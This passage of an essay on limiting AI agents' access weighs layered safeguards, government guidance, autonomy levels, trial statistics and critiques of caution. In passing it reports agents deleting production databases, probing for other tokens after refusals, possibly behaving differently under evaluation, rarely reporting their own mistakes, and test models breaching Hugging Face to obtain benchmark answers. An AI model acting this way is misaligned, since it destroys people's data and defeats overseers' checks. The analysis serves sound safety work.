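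Operators with little time can add a written safety policy in minutes, and it can prevent many mistakes, though it guarantees nothing. Lin and colleagues also tested such a policy against two other defences: a filter on the agent's inputs and outputs, and a system that combined pattern matching with a review of the agent's reasoning. The policy reduced unsafe behaviour more than either alternative in all six combinations of model mode and harness. In the simplest harness, with the model in its faster mode, unsafe behaviour fell from 51% to 41% with the policy and to 29% with all four layers.

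The four layers usually reduce the amount of completed work only slightly. In two of the three harnesses, the share of tasks that received a meaningful response fell by less than two percentage points. In the third, where a second agent criticised each proposed action, it fell by about eight points. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the layers blocking unsafe work, but they also describe a trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms.

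### When an extra layer makes things worse

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices can cause accidents, because each one adds parts that may interact in ways nobody foresaw. One of his cases was the partial meltdown of the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, when a metal plate added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

Safeguards for agents can interact badly too. Railway's confusing responses to delayed deletions could prompt an agent to try another method. If a harness blocks a command and suggests alternatives, the agent may try one that the harness doesn't check.

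Extra layers can also make people less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents with nuclear weapons, warned that people may neglect their own part of a job when they know others are checking too. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 20% of dangerous commands, and the operator adds a classifier that independently misses 11%. If the reviewer stays careful, the two together miss 2.2%. If the reviewer becomes as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the two miss 9.5%, which is still an improvement. But if the classifier missed half of dangerous commands, the two would miss 43%, more than twice what the careful reviewer missed alone. If adding a classifier makes the reviewer this inattentive, it improves safety only if the classifier misses less than about 23%.

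Some organisations use layered safety successfully. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers in the 1980s found that crews did dangerous work with very few accidents, partly because several people checked each step. But those crews also trained constantly, whereas many companies have never practised restoring a database. The crews' record is good evidence that layers can work, but weaker evidence that they will work for an operator who installs them and then leaves them alone.

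A better reply comes from Perrow's own analysis. He thought accidents were most likely in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling, which means that each event follows the last too quickly for anyone to step in. Some safeguards reduce these conditions instead of adding to them. Removing delete rights from an agent's token leaves it fewer ways to interact with the database. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and a 48-hour delay would have given people time to intervene. The objection is much stronger against adding a third reviewing model that has to interpret the decisions of the other two.

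An operator can check whether the layers back one another up by switching them off one at a time on a copy of the system. After removing the written rules and setting the reviewer to approve everything, the operator can run a script that sends a deletion request with each token the agent could find. If the provider accepts any of those requests, only the delay and the backup are left. The operator can test these by checking whether someone notices the deletion in time to cancel it and whether the backup restores the data.

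## Should some access be withheld, and what evidence should unlock it?

Tests on a copy of the system show only whether the safeguards stop the failures that testers thought to try. Six government security agencies doubt that anyone can yet test agents well enough to rely on the results. In May 2026 they advised that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give agents broad access.

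### Why the agencies would keep agents to low-risk work

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners start with permissions, because these determine how much damage an agent can do. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company wants an agent to approve purchases without delays, so it gives the agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker later breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

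Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. An agent tasked with maximizing a system's uptime might turn off security updates because installing them requires a restart. When several agents work together, one agent's mistake can become the next one's input. Their logs are long and repetitive, so people may struggle to trace where a problem started.

An operator could accept these risks if tests showed that such failures were rare enough. But the agencies warn that test results can shift with small changes in wording and cover only some of the conditions of real use. An agent may also behave differently during an evaluation. The agencies write that these gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

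If the agencies are right, an operator can't know how often an agent will fail, but can still limit the harm from a failure. Keeping agents to low-risk work does this without an estimate of the failure rate, and leaves the operator free to change course later. The agencies add that organisations should consider other ways to deal with repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value.

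The agencies' rule against broad access would have helped PocketOS more than their other rule, because most operators would have considered its agent's routine task in the staging environment low-risk.

### Low-risk work only, or more access in phases?

The same guidance recommends "progressively increasing access and autonomy", which seems to conflict with limiting agents to low-risk work. It also recommends human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, but an operator who strictly followed the low-risk rule would never let an agent attempt either.

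One way to reconcile the two is to judge a task's risk with its safeguards in place. Deleting old customer records could count as low-risk once the provider delays deletions and a separate backup has passed a restore test. The operator could then widen an agent's access by making more tasks low-risk in this way.

The low-risk rule may also be temporary. The agencies advise organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks, and to expect unexpected behaviour "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". Reading the rule as temporary fits the guidance as a whole better, although the rule itself has no time limit. CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency, left the rule out of its 1 May notice announcing the guidance, but kept the warning against broad access.

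That warning is compatible with phased access if each phase adds a specific permission. The agencies also want people to control the phases, so that an agent approved for low-risk work can't move on to riskier work by itself. They recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or reduce access, but do not specify what results would be good enough.

### Have the standards matured?

Since May, US agencies have finished some relevant guidance, but most of their planned guidance specifically on agents is still in progress. In September, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, completed guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover tokens in general, but they are useful to anyone whose agents hold tokens.

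In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The title uses "super intelligence" because a presidential order of 29 September told US departments to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but they may also apply to operators. They include least privilege, a clear statement of what each task covers, and a way to stop an agent quickly. The agencies also advise organisations to design their security on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. They leave some areas for future work, including a scoring system for the severity of incidents.

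The guidance that would best fit an operator's needs has not been written yet. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt a long-established catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. By 20 October, NIST had released only an outline for predictive AI. Its work on how agents should prove their identity includes a blog series, whose second post is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work that includes updating NIST's incident guidelines and dividing responsibility more clearly between developers and operators.

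Even finished standards may not be binding. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's agent initiatives are not regulations, but that NIST frameworks often influence purchasing requirements and what supervisors expect of regulated companies. For now, operators have to decide how much evidence should unlock more access.

### How much control to hand over

The six agencies would limit which tasks agents do, while Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would limit how much control people give up to them. They distinguish five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths a developer wrote. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and how, and at the fourth, which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

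Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, company materials and news reports, and examined how the benefits and risks changed with autonomy. Some benefits increased, such as the amount of work an accurate agent could do without help. But the risks to safety, privacy and security also increased, and the researchers found no clear benefit from full autonomy. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may find an unforeseen way around such a block.

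Mitchell and colleagues analyzed claims about agents, so their paper does not show how often autonomous agents fail. Their conclusion also depends on the definition of full autonomy. They object to agents that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents now routinely write and run code, which would put them at the highest level of autonomy, but an agent confined to a sandbox with a narrowly scoped access token can't go beyond those constraints. An operator can apply their argument by running an agent's code only where something outside the model limits what it can do.

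They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error. Human control worked because those people could check other sources, whereas Anthropic's testers had only a command on a screen. An operator who reserves a decision for a person should therefore give that person an independent way to check the facts.

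Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could compensate for human error and that very capable AI could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over even the most capable systems.

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes increasing an agent's autonomy in small steps. The proposal is meant to prevent catastrophes as serious as human extinction, but an operator could use the same method for smaller risks. A developer or operator first lists the actions the agent may take, leaving out any that are dangerous by themselves, so the remaining danger comes from combinations of actions. The agent may take *T* actions in a row without human involvement once there is enough evidence that every sequence of up to *T* − 1 actions has very low risk. For example, good evidence about sequences of up to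 20 actions would allow 21. Once the agent reaches its limit, it must stop or continue under close supervision. A regulator would review the list, the limit and the evidence before allowing the agent to operate.

Osogami concedes that the length of a sequence does not measure its risk directly. PocketOS's agent deleted a volume with a single request, while another agent might read a thousand logs without harming anything. Osogami suggests counting only actions with effects outside the agent, such as requests to other services. Testing every sequence would also be impossible, since an agent with 20 possible actions has 160,000 possible sequences of four, so the evidence has to come from a sample. When separate agents affect the same system, nobody may know how long their combined sequence is, and Osogami leaves this problem unsolved.

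Under the proposal, an agent could count its own actions and stop at the limit. Having the harness count them would be safer, because the harness can stop the agent regardless of the model's output. Osogami acknowledges that the method would slow the growth of autonomy and says this is intentional.

### Decisions already reserved for people

In industrial plants, language models usually work at some distance from the equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, covers the systems that control physical equipment at sites such as dams and wastewater plants. It describes companies as typically using predictive models close to the equipment, for narrow jobs such as detecting early signs of a fault, and language models mostly on business networks, sometimes with data exported from the plant.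 Where AI supports site supervisors, it recommends actions and they decide whether to take them.

That describes common practice and is not a ban. But according to Secure IoT Office's *CISA and Five Allies Tell You Not to Put LLMs in Safety-Critical* (2026), the guidance also warns against relying primarily on language models for safety-critical decisions. The guidance is still current, and the six agencies referred readers to it in May 2026.

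CISA and its partners are also concerned that false alarms from AI can distract staff and cause further mistakes, and that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment without it. Staff at a company whose agents manage its databases could lose their skills in the same way. If the company plans to revoke an agent's access after a failure, someone there still has to know how to do the work.

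Governments' firmest promises to keep humans in control concern nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements supporting human control from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Pakistan. The United States repeated its commitment in May 2026. In its defence act for 2025, Congress also made it US policy that AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use these weapons.

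These promises are less exact than they sound because the governments have not agreed what human control requires. A person who approves a computer's recommendation within seconds might count as being in control. The major nuclear powers are also not discussing how to enforce human control.

In December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and urging nuclear states to publish policies affirming this (RSIS, 2026). The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, although all seven had endorsed human control in some form. The resolution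 also put the issue on the agenda of the Assembly's disarmament committee for 2026.

Some of the reasons for reserving a nuclear launch for people also apply to deleting a company's last backup, though the stakes are far lower. One error could do unbearable harm, and nobody can collect a long record of real cases to show that an agent would get it right. The decision is also so rare that leaving it to a person takes almost no time. An operator should withhold this kind of access even from an agent with an excellent record on other work.

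### How many clean trials are enough?

For more ordinary permissions, an operator can quantify the burden of proof. If an agent has a probability *p* of making a harmful mistake on each deletion, and the deletions are independent, the chance that it handles *n* deletions without such a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out values of *p* that would give this clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest remaining value solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

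Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials is therefore about 3/*n*, the limit given earlier. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

If the agent makes a mistake during the trials, the operator needs more of them:

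| Harmful mistakes | 95% upper bound on the rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |

The operator should choose the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the agent seem safer than it is. Even a good agent can fail this test. An agent that averages one mistake per 100,000 deletions is ten times better than the standard requires, but it has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 30,000 trials.

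One in 10,000 is not the right standard for every permission. If the agent takes *N* actions a year, each mistake costs at most *L*, and the operator will accept an expected loss of *B* a year, the failure rate has to be below *B*/(*NL*). Demonstrating that takes about 3*NL*/*B* clean trials. For an agent that makes ten deletions a day and an acceptable loss of $2,000 a year, the numbers are:

| Permission | Most that one mistake can cost | Clean trials needed | Time at ten a day |
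|---|---|---|---|
| Delete volumes that the provider can restore | $200 | 1,100 | Under 4 months |
| Delete permanently, up to a cap | $5,000 | 27,000 | 7.5 years |
| Delete anything permanently | $1,000,000 | 5.5 million | 1,500 years |

No operator will wait 1,500 years, and even that figure is too low if the loss would close the company. Limiting the damage is much faster than proving the agent is reliable. If the operator lowers the cap from $5,000 to $500, the agent needs only about 2,700 trials, which take nine months.

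### Which trials count?

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the work the agent will do with its new permission, but they often don't. An agent that has read 30,000 logs without causing damage has had no chance to delete the wrong volume. Its record may show that it rarely confuses one volume with another, but not whether it would delete one to clear an error. Only trials in which the agent could have made the harmful mistake should count towards the 30,000.

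A new model version also makes the old record less relevant, because the new version may be less careful than the last one, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months apart, so an operator who wanted 30,000 new trials for each version would have to run about 500 a day, and would finish just as the next version arrived. But evidence about controls that don't depend on the model is still valid. If the provider refused a token's deletion requests last month, it should still refuse them when a new model uses the token. The same is true of a delay before deletions take effect.

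Trials of ordinary work reveal little about how an agent handles emergencies, because they include so few. If one task in 1,000 involves an emergency, 30,000 trials will include about 30. Even if the agent handles all 30 correctly, it could still fail in nearly one emergency in ten. Agents may also be less careful in emergencies, as they were after errors in Yang, Bu and colleagues' tests. Clean trials can't give a failure rate for attacks either, because attackers choose situations where the agent is most likely to fail.

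Operators can get many more trials by having the agent work on copies of a database. This is safe and quick, but 30,000 versions of the same request may reveal little more than the first hundred. The agent may also recognise that it is being tested. Osogami warns that an advanced agent could behave harmlessly until a certain date, by which time it would be in use. Trials on real work avoid some of these problems, but they are slower and can do damage.

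Someone also has to notice the mistakes, because agents seldom report their own. If the operator's checks detect only half of them, 30,000 trials with no detected mistakes support an upper bound of one mistake in 5,000 trials instead of one in 10,000.

### A ladder of access

An operator can use this evidence to widen access in four steps. For an agent that cleans up old storage volumes, they might be:

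| Step | What the agent may do | What should come before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Read | List volumes and read logs, with passwords and keys hidden | It identifies volumes and their owners correctly, and no token it can find allows deletion |
| Propose | Name volumes for a person to delete | Enough of its proposals match decisions that people made independently |
| Act reversibly | Delete volumes that the provider keeps for a week | It has enough clean trials, and staff have practised restoring a volume |
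| Act irreversibly within a cap | Permanently delete up to $500 worth of data a day, from a list of test volumes | The operator raises the cap only with new evidence |

The agent's proposals are the first relevant trials, because the agent has to choose what to delete but can't delete it. People should decide which volumes to delete before they see the agent's answer. If they only approve its proposals, they may miss some of its mistakes, and the record will then show fewer mistakes than the agent made.

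The harness or the provider has to enforce the cap, and the cap has to apply to the combined total for all the agents that share the permission. Ten agents that can each delete $500 worth of data a day can delete $5,000 worth between them.

An agent should lose access much faster than it gains access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A near-miss should be enough to trigger these rules. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent asks to delete the wrong volume and the provider refuses, nobody loses any data, but the operator should still count the request as a failure and return the agent to making proposals. An agent that looks for another token after a refusal should return to read-only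 access, with fewer files available.

An agent may also have to move to a lower level of access when it has done nothing wrong. If a backup fails its restore test, deletions that were reversible the day before may now be permanent. A new model should start by proposing actions and work through a saved set of difficult cases, including every past near-miss. One of the October practices is to check and strengthen containment after an incident, before the agent resumes work.

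Giving an agent more access should require a decision by someone responsible for the data, preferably not the developer who wants the job done faster.

Operators should withhold some permissions regardless of the evidence about an agent. The six agencies advise that agents should not be able to change their own permissions or write to the logs that record their actions. An agent with either ability could undermine the evidence its operator uses to decide how much access to give it. Agents should also not be able to delete the backups that make their other actions reversible.

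For emergencies, the operator can give the agent a separate permission to take an action that is easy to undo, such as disconnecting a compromised server from the network while keeping its data. The agent could then contain an intrusion at night without being able to delete anything. Staff can rehearse this with the agent on copies of different servers, with false alarms mixed in. About 300 varied rehearsals without a mistake would be evidence that the agent fails in fewer than 1% of similar emergencies.

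## Are these precautions too conservative?

An operator who took all these precautions would limit the permissions of every access token, practise restoring backups and run hundreds of rehearsals before letting an agent permanently delete anything. Critics object that this reduces output too much, that people with the same access are no safer than agents, and that developers switch off strict rules. They also argue that organisations become safe by recovering from mistakes, and that delay can itself cause harm.

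### What restriction costs

In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more code changes, and that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If the 25% figure is right, approval prompts are very expensive. Ten developers who each cost $200,000 a year would produce an extra $500,000 worth of work without them, so the prompts would have to prevent $500,000 in losses every year to pay for themselves.

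The true effect is probably smaller, because these users chose auto mode. Developers who give agents long tasks, or run several at once, gain most from fewer interruptions and would probably submit more code in any mode. If they were already submitting 15% more than their colleagues, auto mode would have added only about 9% (1.25 ÷ 1.15). Anthropic does not say whether it compared these users with other developers or with their own earlier output. Counting code changes also gives a one-line fix the same weight as a month's project.

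Anthropic's rollout of auto mode could provide better evidence. On 14 August 2026, the mode became the default for new sessions on some plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Comparing how output changed in the two groups would reduce the effect of users' own choices, though the groups differ in other ways.

Yan's trial provides an independent estimate of how long approvals take. Participants who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At that rate, 100 prompts would take 13 minutes, less than 3% of a working day. Developers reading technical commands may need longer, and the estimate excludes the time they take to resume their work.

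Waiting for a person to read an agent's question can take far longer than the reading itself. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three code changes. If it had stopped to ask a question at 10:15, it would have lost nearly the whole night.

Nuro's engineers got this result while still blocking the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and everything in it. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against what the agent could get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be". Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they may not be typical, but they show that a team can drop most prompts without giving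 an agent every permission.

The 25% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much narrow credentials slow work down. An operator can estimate this directly. If a developer spends ten minutes a week on production deletions that the agent isn't allowed to do, the restriction takes up about 0.4% of a 40-hour week. It takes much more time when it blocks work the agent does all day. In one of the tests of least privilege described earlier, even the leanest policy blocked 8.8% of ordinary tasks.

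Some experienced programmers accept more risk. Steve Yegge, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that he liked giving his coding agents more and more permissions to see how productive they could become. He had not yet given them access to his bank account, but he did give one access to his production systems on Google Cloud, and it promptly wiped a production database password and locked his network.

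Yegge still considers agents extremely powerful tools, but calls running them without permission checks "dangerous and stupid" unless the user is willing to risk the code and systems involved. That position is reasonable for someone who will bear the loss, but harder to defend for a company like PocketOS, whose customers had not agreed to the risk.

### People delete databases too

On 31 January 2017, a GitLab engineer was trying to repair a standby copy of the company's main database. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the engineer meant to empty the standby's data folder but ran the command on the main server. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but it had already deleted about 300 GB of data.

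GitLab's usual recovery methods then failed too. Its daily backups were missing because the backup program was the wrong version for the database. The program had sent warnings by email, but the receiving server rejected them. The standby was already empty, and nobody had turned on disk snapshots for the database servers. Staff restored the site from a copy that an engineer had made about six hours earlier for a test. GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours and permanently lost some of that day's changes, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

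Four weeks later, an AWS employee was following an established procedure to remove a few servers from S3, the company's storage service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* reports that the employee entered one input incorrectly and removed many more servers than intended. S3 in that region took more than four hours to return to normal, and other AWS services that depended on it also failed.

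These accidents weaken the case for treating agents as uniquely dangerous. GitLab's engineer confused two servers, much as PocketOS's agent apparently confused two environments. The engineer reacted quickly but could not save the data, because a destructive command runs just as fast when a person sends it.

Amazon makes a similar argument about the December 2025 outage involving its agent Kiro. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company called it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". On this view, the remedy is to narrow the engineer's permissions, which protects the system from both people and agents.

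That is a good argument for narrow credentials, but it doesn't show that a role suitable for a person is suitable for an agent. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages involving AI tools were "entirely foreseeable". Engadget reports that Amazon's managers wanted 80% of employees to use Kiro every week. More use creates more chances for an overly broad role to cause damage. Amazon's new peer review requirement may help, although The Stack noted that the company had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents' access.

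To decide whether agents need stricter limits than people, an operator would ideally compare the error rates of agents and people doing the same work with the same access. The accounts from GitLab and AWS can't provide these rates because each describes one accident and not the thousands of commands that went well. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, but compared them only with one another.

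Their results still help with part of the question. They ran each model five times on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

Consistency remained low even among the leading models. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. But the newest models broke the customer-service rules less often, and most violations were not severe. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. These results come from only two benchmarks, an AI model judged the violations, and companies have released newer models since.

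Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents need to be more reliable as they become more autonomous. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant if somebody checks its work, but that failure rate may be unacceptable if nobody does. This is a reason to put tighter limits on an unattended agent than on an engineer who is watching the result.

Agents also act far more often than people. Suppose an engineer makes five changes to production a day and an agent makes 500. If the agent is a tenth as likely to make a mistake on each change, it will still make ten times as many mistakes a day. That may be acceptable when the mistakes are recoverable, since the agent also does 100 times the work. But when a single mistake could close the company, the number of mistakes a day matters more than the rate per change.

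Copies of one agent can also fail together. Suppose 50 copies each maintain a different customer's database, and each has a 1% chance of misreading a maintenance instruction and deleting its database. If the errors are independent, there is about a 39% chance of losing at least one database, but almost no chance of losing them all. If the copies all make the same errors, there is a 1% chance of losing all 50 at once. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a company that can restore one database in an afternoon may not be able to restore 50.

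The low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found suggests that copies will not always act alike, but a shared instruction or flaw could still mislead most of them. An operator can limit the damage by trying a change on one database and waiting before letting the other agents proceed. In 2017, AWS put similar limits on a tool used by its human staff. The tool now removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would leave part of the system below its minimum capacity.

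### Rules that developers switch off

In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used this mode at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Of the people actively using Claude Code from the command line, 49.5% had also created a permanent rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python, which gives the agent nearly as much freedom.

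A strict safeguard may protect less than a milder one if more developers disable it. Suppose a strict safeguard stops 95% of dangerous actions when it is on, but 40% of developers disable it, while a milder one stops 80% and only 5% disable it. If developers who disable a safeguard face the same risks as those who keep it, the strict one stops 57% of dangerous actions overall and the milder one stops 76%.

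The June figures may overstate the danger. Someone who bypassed the prompts once, in a sandbox containing nothing valuable, counts towards the 62%, and Anthropic does not say how many sessions ran in sandboxes like this. The figures also come from before auto mode became the default, and Anthropic published them to explain that change. But they show that an operator can't assume developers will leave approval prompts on.

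The evidence against frequent approval prompts is much stronger than the evidence against restriction in general. A developer can turn off prompts with one setting, but can't give a token delete rights if only an administrator can issue broader tokens. A restricted token also doesn't interrupt work until the agent tries to do something the token doesn't allow.

Even so, developers will be tempted to get around narrow access if it often blocks legitimate work. A developer whose agent fails every hour for lack of a permission will ask for a broader token or borrow one. The Cursor user who turned off delete protection did so to clear out duplicate files, a legitimate task that the protection blocked. Operators should therefore track how often each restriction blocks work that somebody later approves, and adjust the restriction before developers find a way around it.

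Wang and colleagues also point out that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's access, but the products they studied had no systematic way to narrow it again. They compare this with web browsers, where people click through more than 90% of warnings about a site's security certificate without reading them. An operator can make exceptions expire after a day or at the end of a task, so that one impatient click does not widen access permanently.

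Companies can also replace permission prompts with checks that developers will leave on. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Since mid-May, about 10% of Gusto's sessions had included at least one blocked action. This doesn't show that the blocks were correct, but a check that blocks some actions is safer than one that developers always bypass.

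### Learning from mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky would have objected to requiring an agent to prove itself before it gets access. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he wrote a letter to *American Scientist* defending risk-taking. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) argues that people learn by making errors and correcting them, so demanding guarantees against error would stop them from doing anything new.

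Wildavsky argued that possible harms vastly outnumber those that have happened, so ruling them all out takes a great deal of money and attention, which are then unavailable for dealing with surprises. In his view, fewer trials also mean fewer discovered faults, so later versions of the technology remain more dangerous than they need to be. He called the effort to prevent harm in advance "anticipation" and the capacity to recover from it "resilience", and thought that societies relied too much on anticipation.

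GitLab followed similar reasoning after its engineer deleted the database. It could have restricted the deletion command, but noted that this would not protect against disk corruption or the many other ways of losing data. The company focused instead on making recovery easier and showing staff more clearly which server they were using. It planned hourly snapshots and automatic backup tests, and decided to make someone responsible for keeping data safe. Unlike a list of forbidden commands, these measures protect against causes of data loss that nobody has thought of.

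An operator can take the same approach with agents. If a deleted volume is easy to restore, the operator may learn more by letting an agent delete some volumes than by reading its proposals for another month. Requiring 30,000 clean trials before the first reversible deletion would be the kind of precaution Wildavsky opposed.

But the argument is weaker when recovery is impossible. Wildavsky conceded that relying entirely on resilience would overload people's capacity to respond, and that they should still guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes circumstances in which people need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". The permanent deletion of irreplaceable data is such a difficulty for an operator.

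Wildavsky developed his theory in the 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. Short's review of the book, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), finds that its examples make a strong case for resilience except when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. Both conditions hold for some permissions. For example, an operator may not know when an agent will delete the only copy of a database, but knows what would happen if it did and how to prevent it. The operator can withhold the permission or make a second copy without knowing every way the agent might fail.

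Resilience also takes resources. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, list organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication among the things a society needs to recover from unexpected harm. A small company with one database and no administrator is much less able to recover than a large company with spare servers and staff who practise restoring them, so it has more reason to prevent losses.

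Short also objects on grounds of fairness that Wildavsky focused on total benefits and harms and paid little attention to who received them. Wildavsky argued that a system stays safe only if its parts take risks. After the PocketOS incident, Railway improved its deletion process, which made other customers safer. But part of the harm from the incident fell on car-rental firms that lost a Saturday's bookings and had not chosen to take the risk.

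In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience in AI policy. They say that nobody can assign well-founded probabilities to AI's largest risks, and that precaution suits AI poorly because its risks are hard to determine before people use it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, since everyone would then depend on a single line of defence. They prefer measures that limit damage wherever it starts, such as better cyber-security and early warnings.

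Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about government policy, and much of it does not apply to an operator's own systems. They prefer control at the lowest possible level, which includes the organisation that deploys the AI. They also treat least privilege as a basic principle of security, and object to giving a model more access to sensitive data so that it can make better safety decisions. An operator who narrows the permissions on an agent's token and keeps a separate backup is taking the kind of local precaution they favour.

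They are less persuasive when they predict how organisations will behave. They expect an AI system to prove reliable in less critical settings long before anyone gives it access to consequential decisions. PocketOS's agent got such access by finding a token in a file, without anyone deciding it was ready. An operator has to require evidence of reliability and check what the agent can reach, because this will not always happen in ordinary adoption.

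In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their view and list three features that make a government intervention harder to justify: it restricts an activity before there is clear evidence of harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic processes. Only the first usually applies when a company restricts its own agent. The company still needs a good reason to give up useful work, but it doesn't need the justification a government needs to restrict everyone else.

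### When waiting does the damage

The case against delay is strongest in cyber-defence, where attackers can use agents without asking anyone for approval. Narayanan and Kapoor note that attackers can skip the slow process organisations follow to adopt a technology. If a defender's agent has to wait for a person to approve every action, the attacker may finish first.

OpenAI's test models showed how capable an attacking agent can be when they breached Hugging Face. The Australian Signals Directorate (July 2026) reported that, while trying to complete a hacking benchmark, the models found a previously unknown flaw in software OpenAI was hosting. They used it to reach the internet, then searched Hugging Face's systems for the benchmark's solution. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

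The agency concluded that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for security, but repeated the joint guidance's advice on minimum permissions, human approval and phased autonomy. That advice does not cover what a defender should do when approval would come too late.

Much defensive work doesn't require destructive access. An agent can look for flaws in a copy of the company's software, or search the company's logs for signs of an intruder, without permission to delete anything. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that defenders have often gained more than attackers from automated tools for finding flaws, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. An operator can give a defensive agent most of this advantage by granting it broad read access while keeping passwords and keys hidden.

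When action is urgent, the operator can compare the cost of waiting with the cost of a false alarm. Suppose an intruder does $20,000 of damage an hour and the engineer on call takes half an hour to respond. Waiting for approval costs $10,000 if the alarm is real. If the alarm is false, disconnecting the server at once costs $1,000 in lost business before the engineer reconnects it. The agent should disconnect the server without waiting if more than about 9% of such alarms are real.

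Suppose the agent would wipe the server instead, and wiping a healthy one would cost $200,000. If wiping stopped the intruder no faster, it would be worth doing without approval only if more than 95% of alarms were real. The need for speed therefore supports approving easily undone actions in advance, but rarely justifies permission to destroy data.

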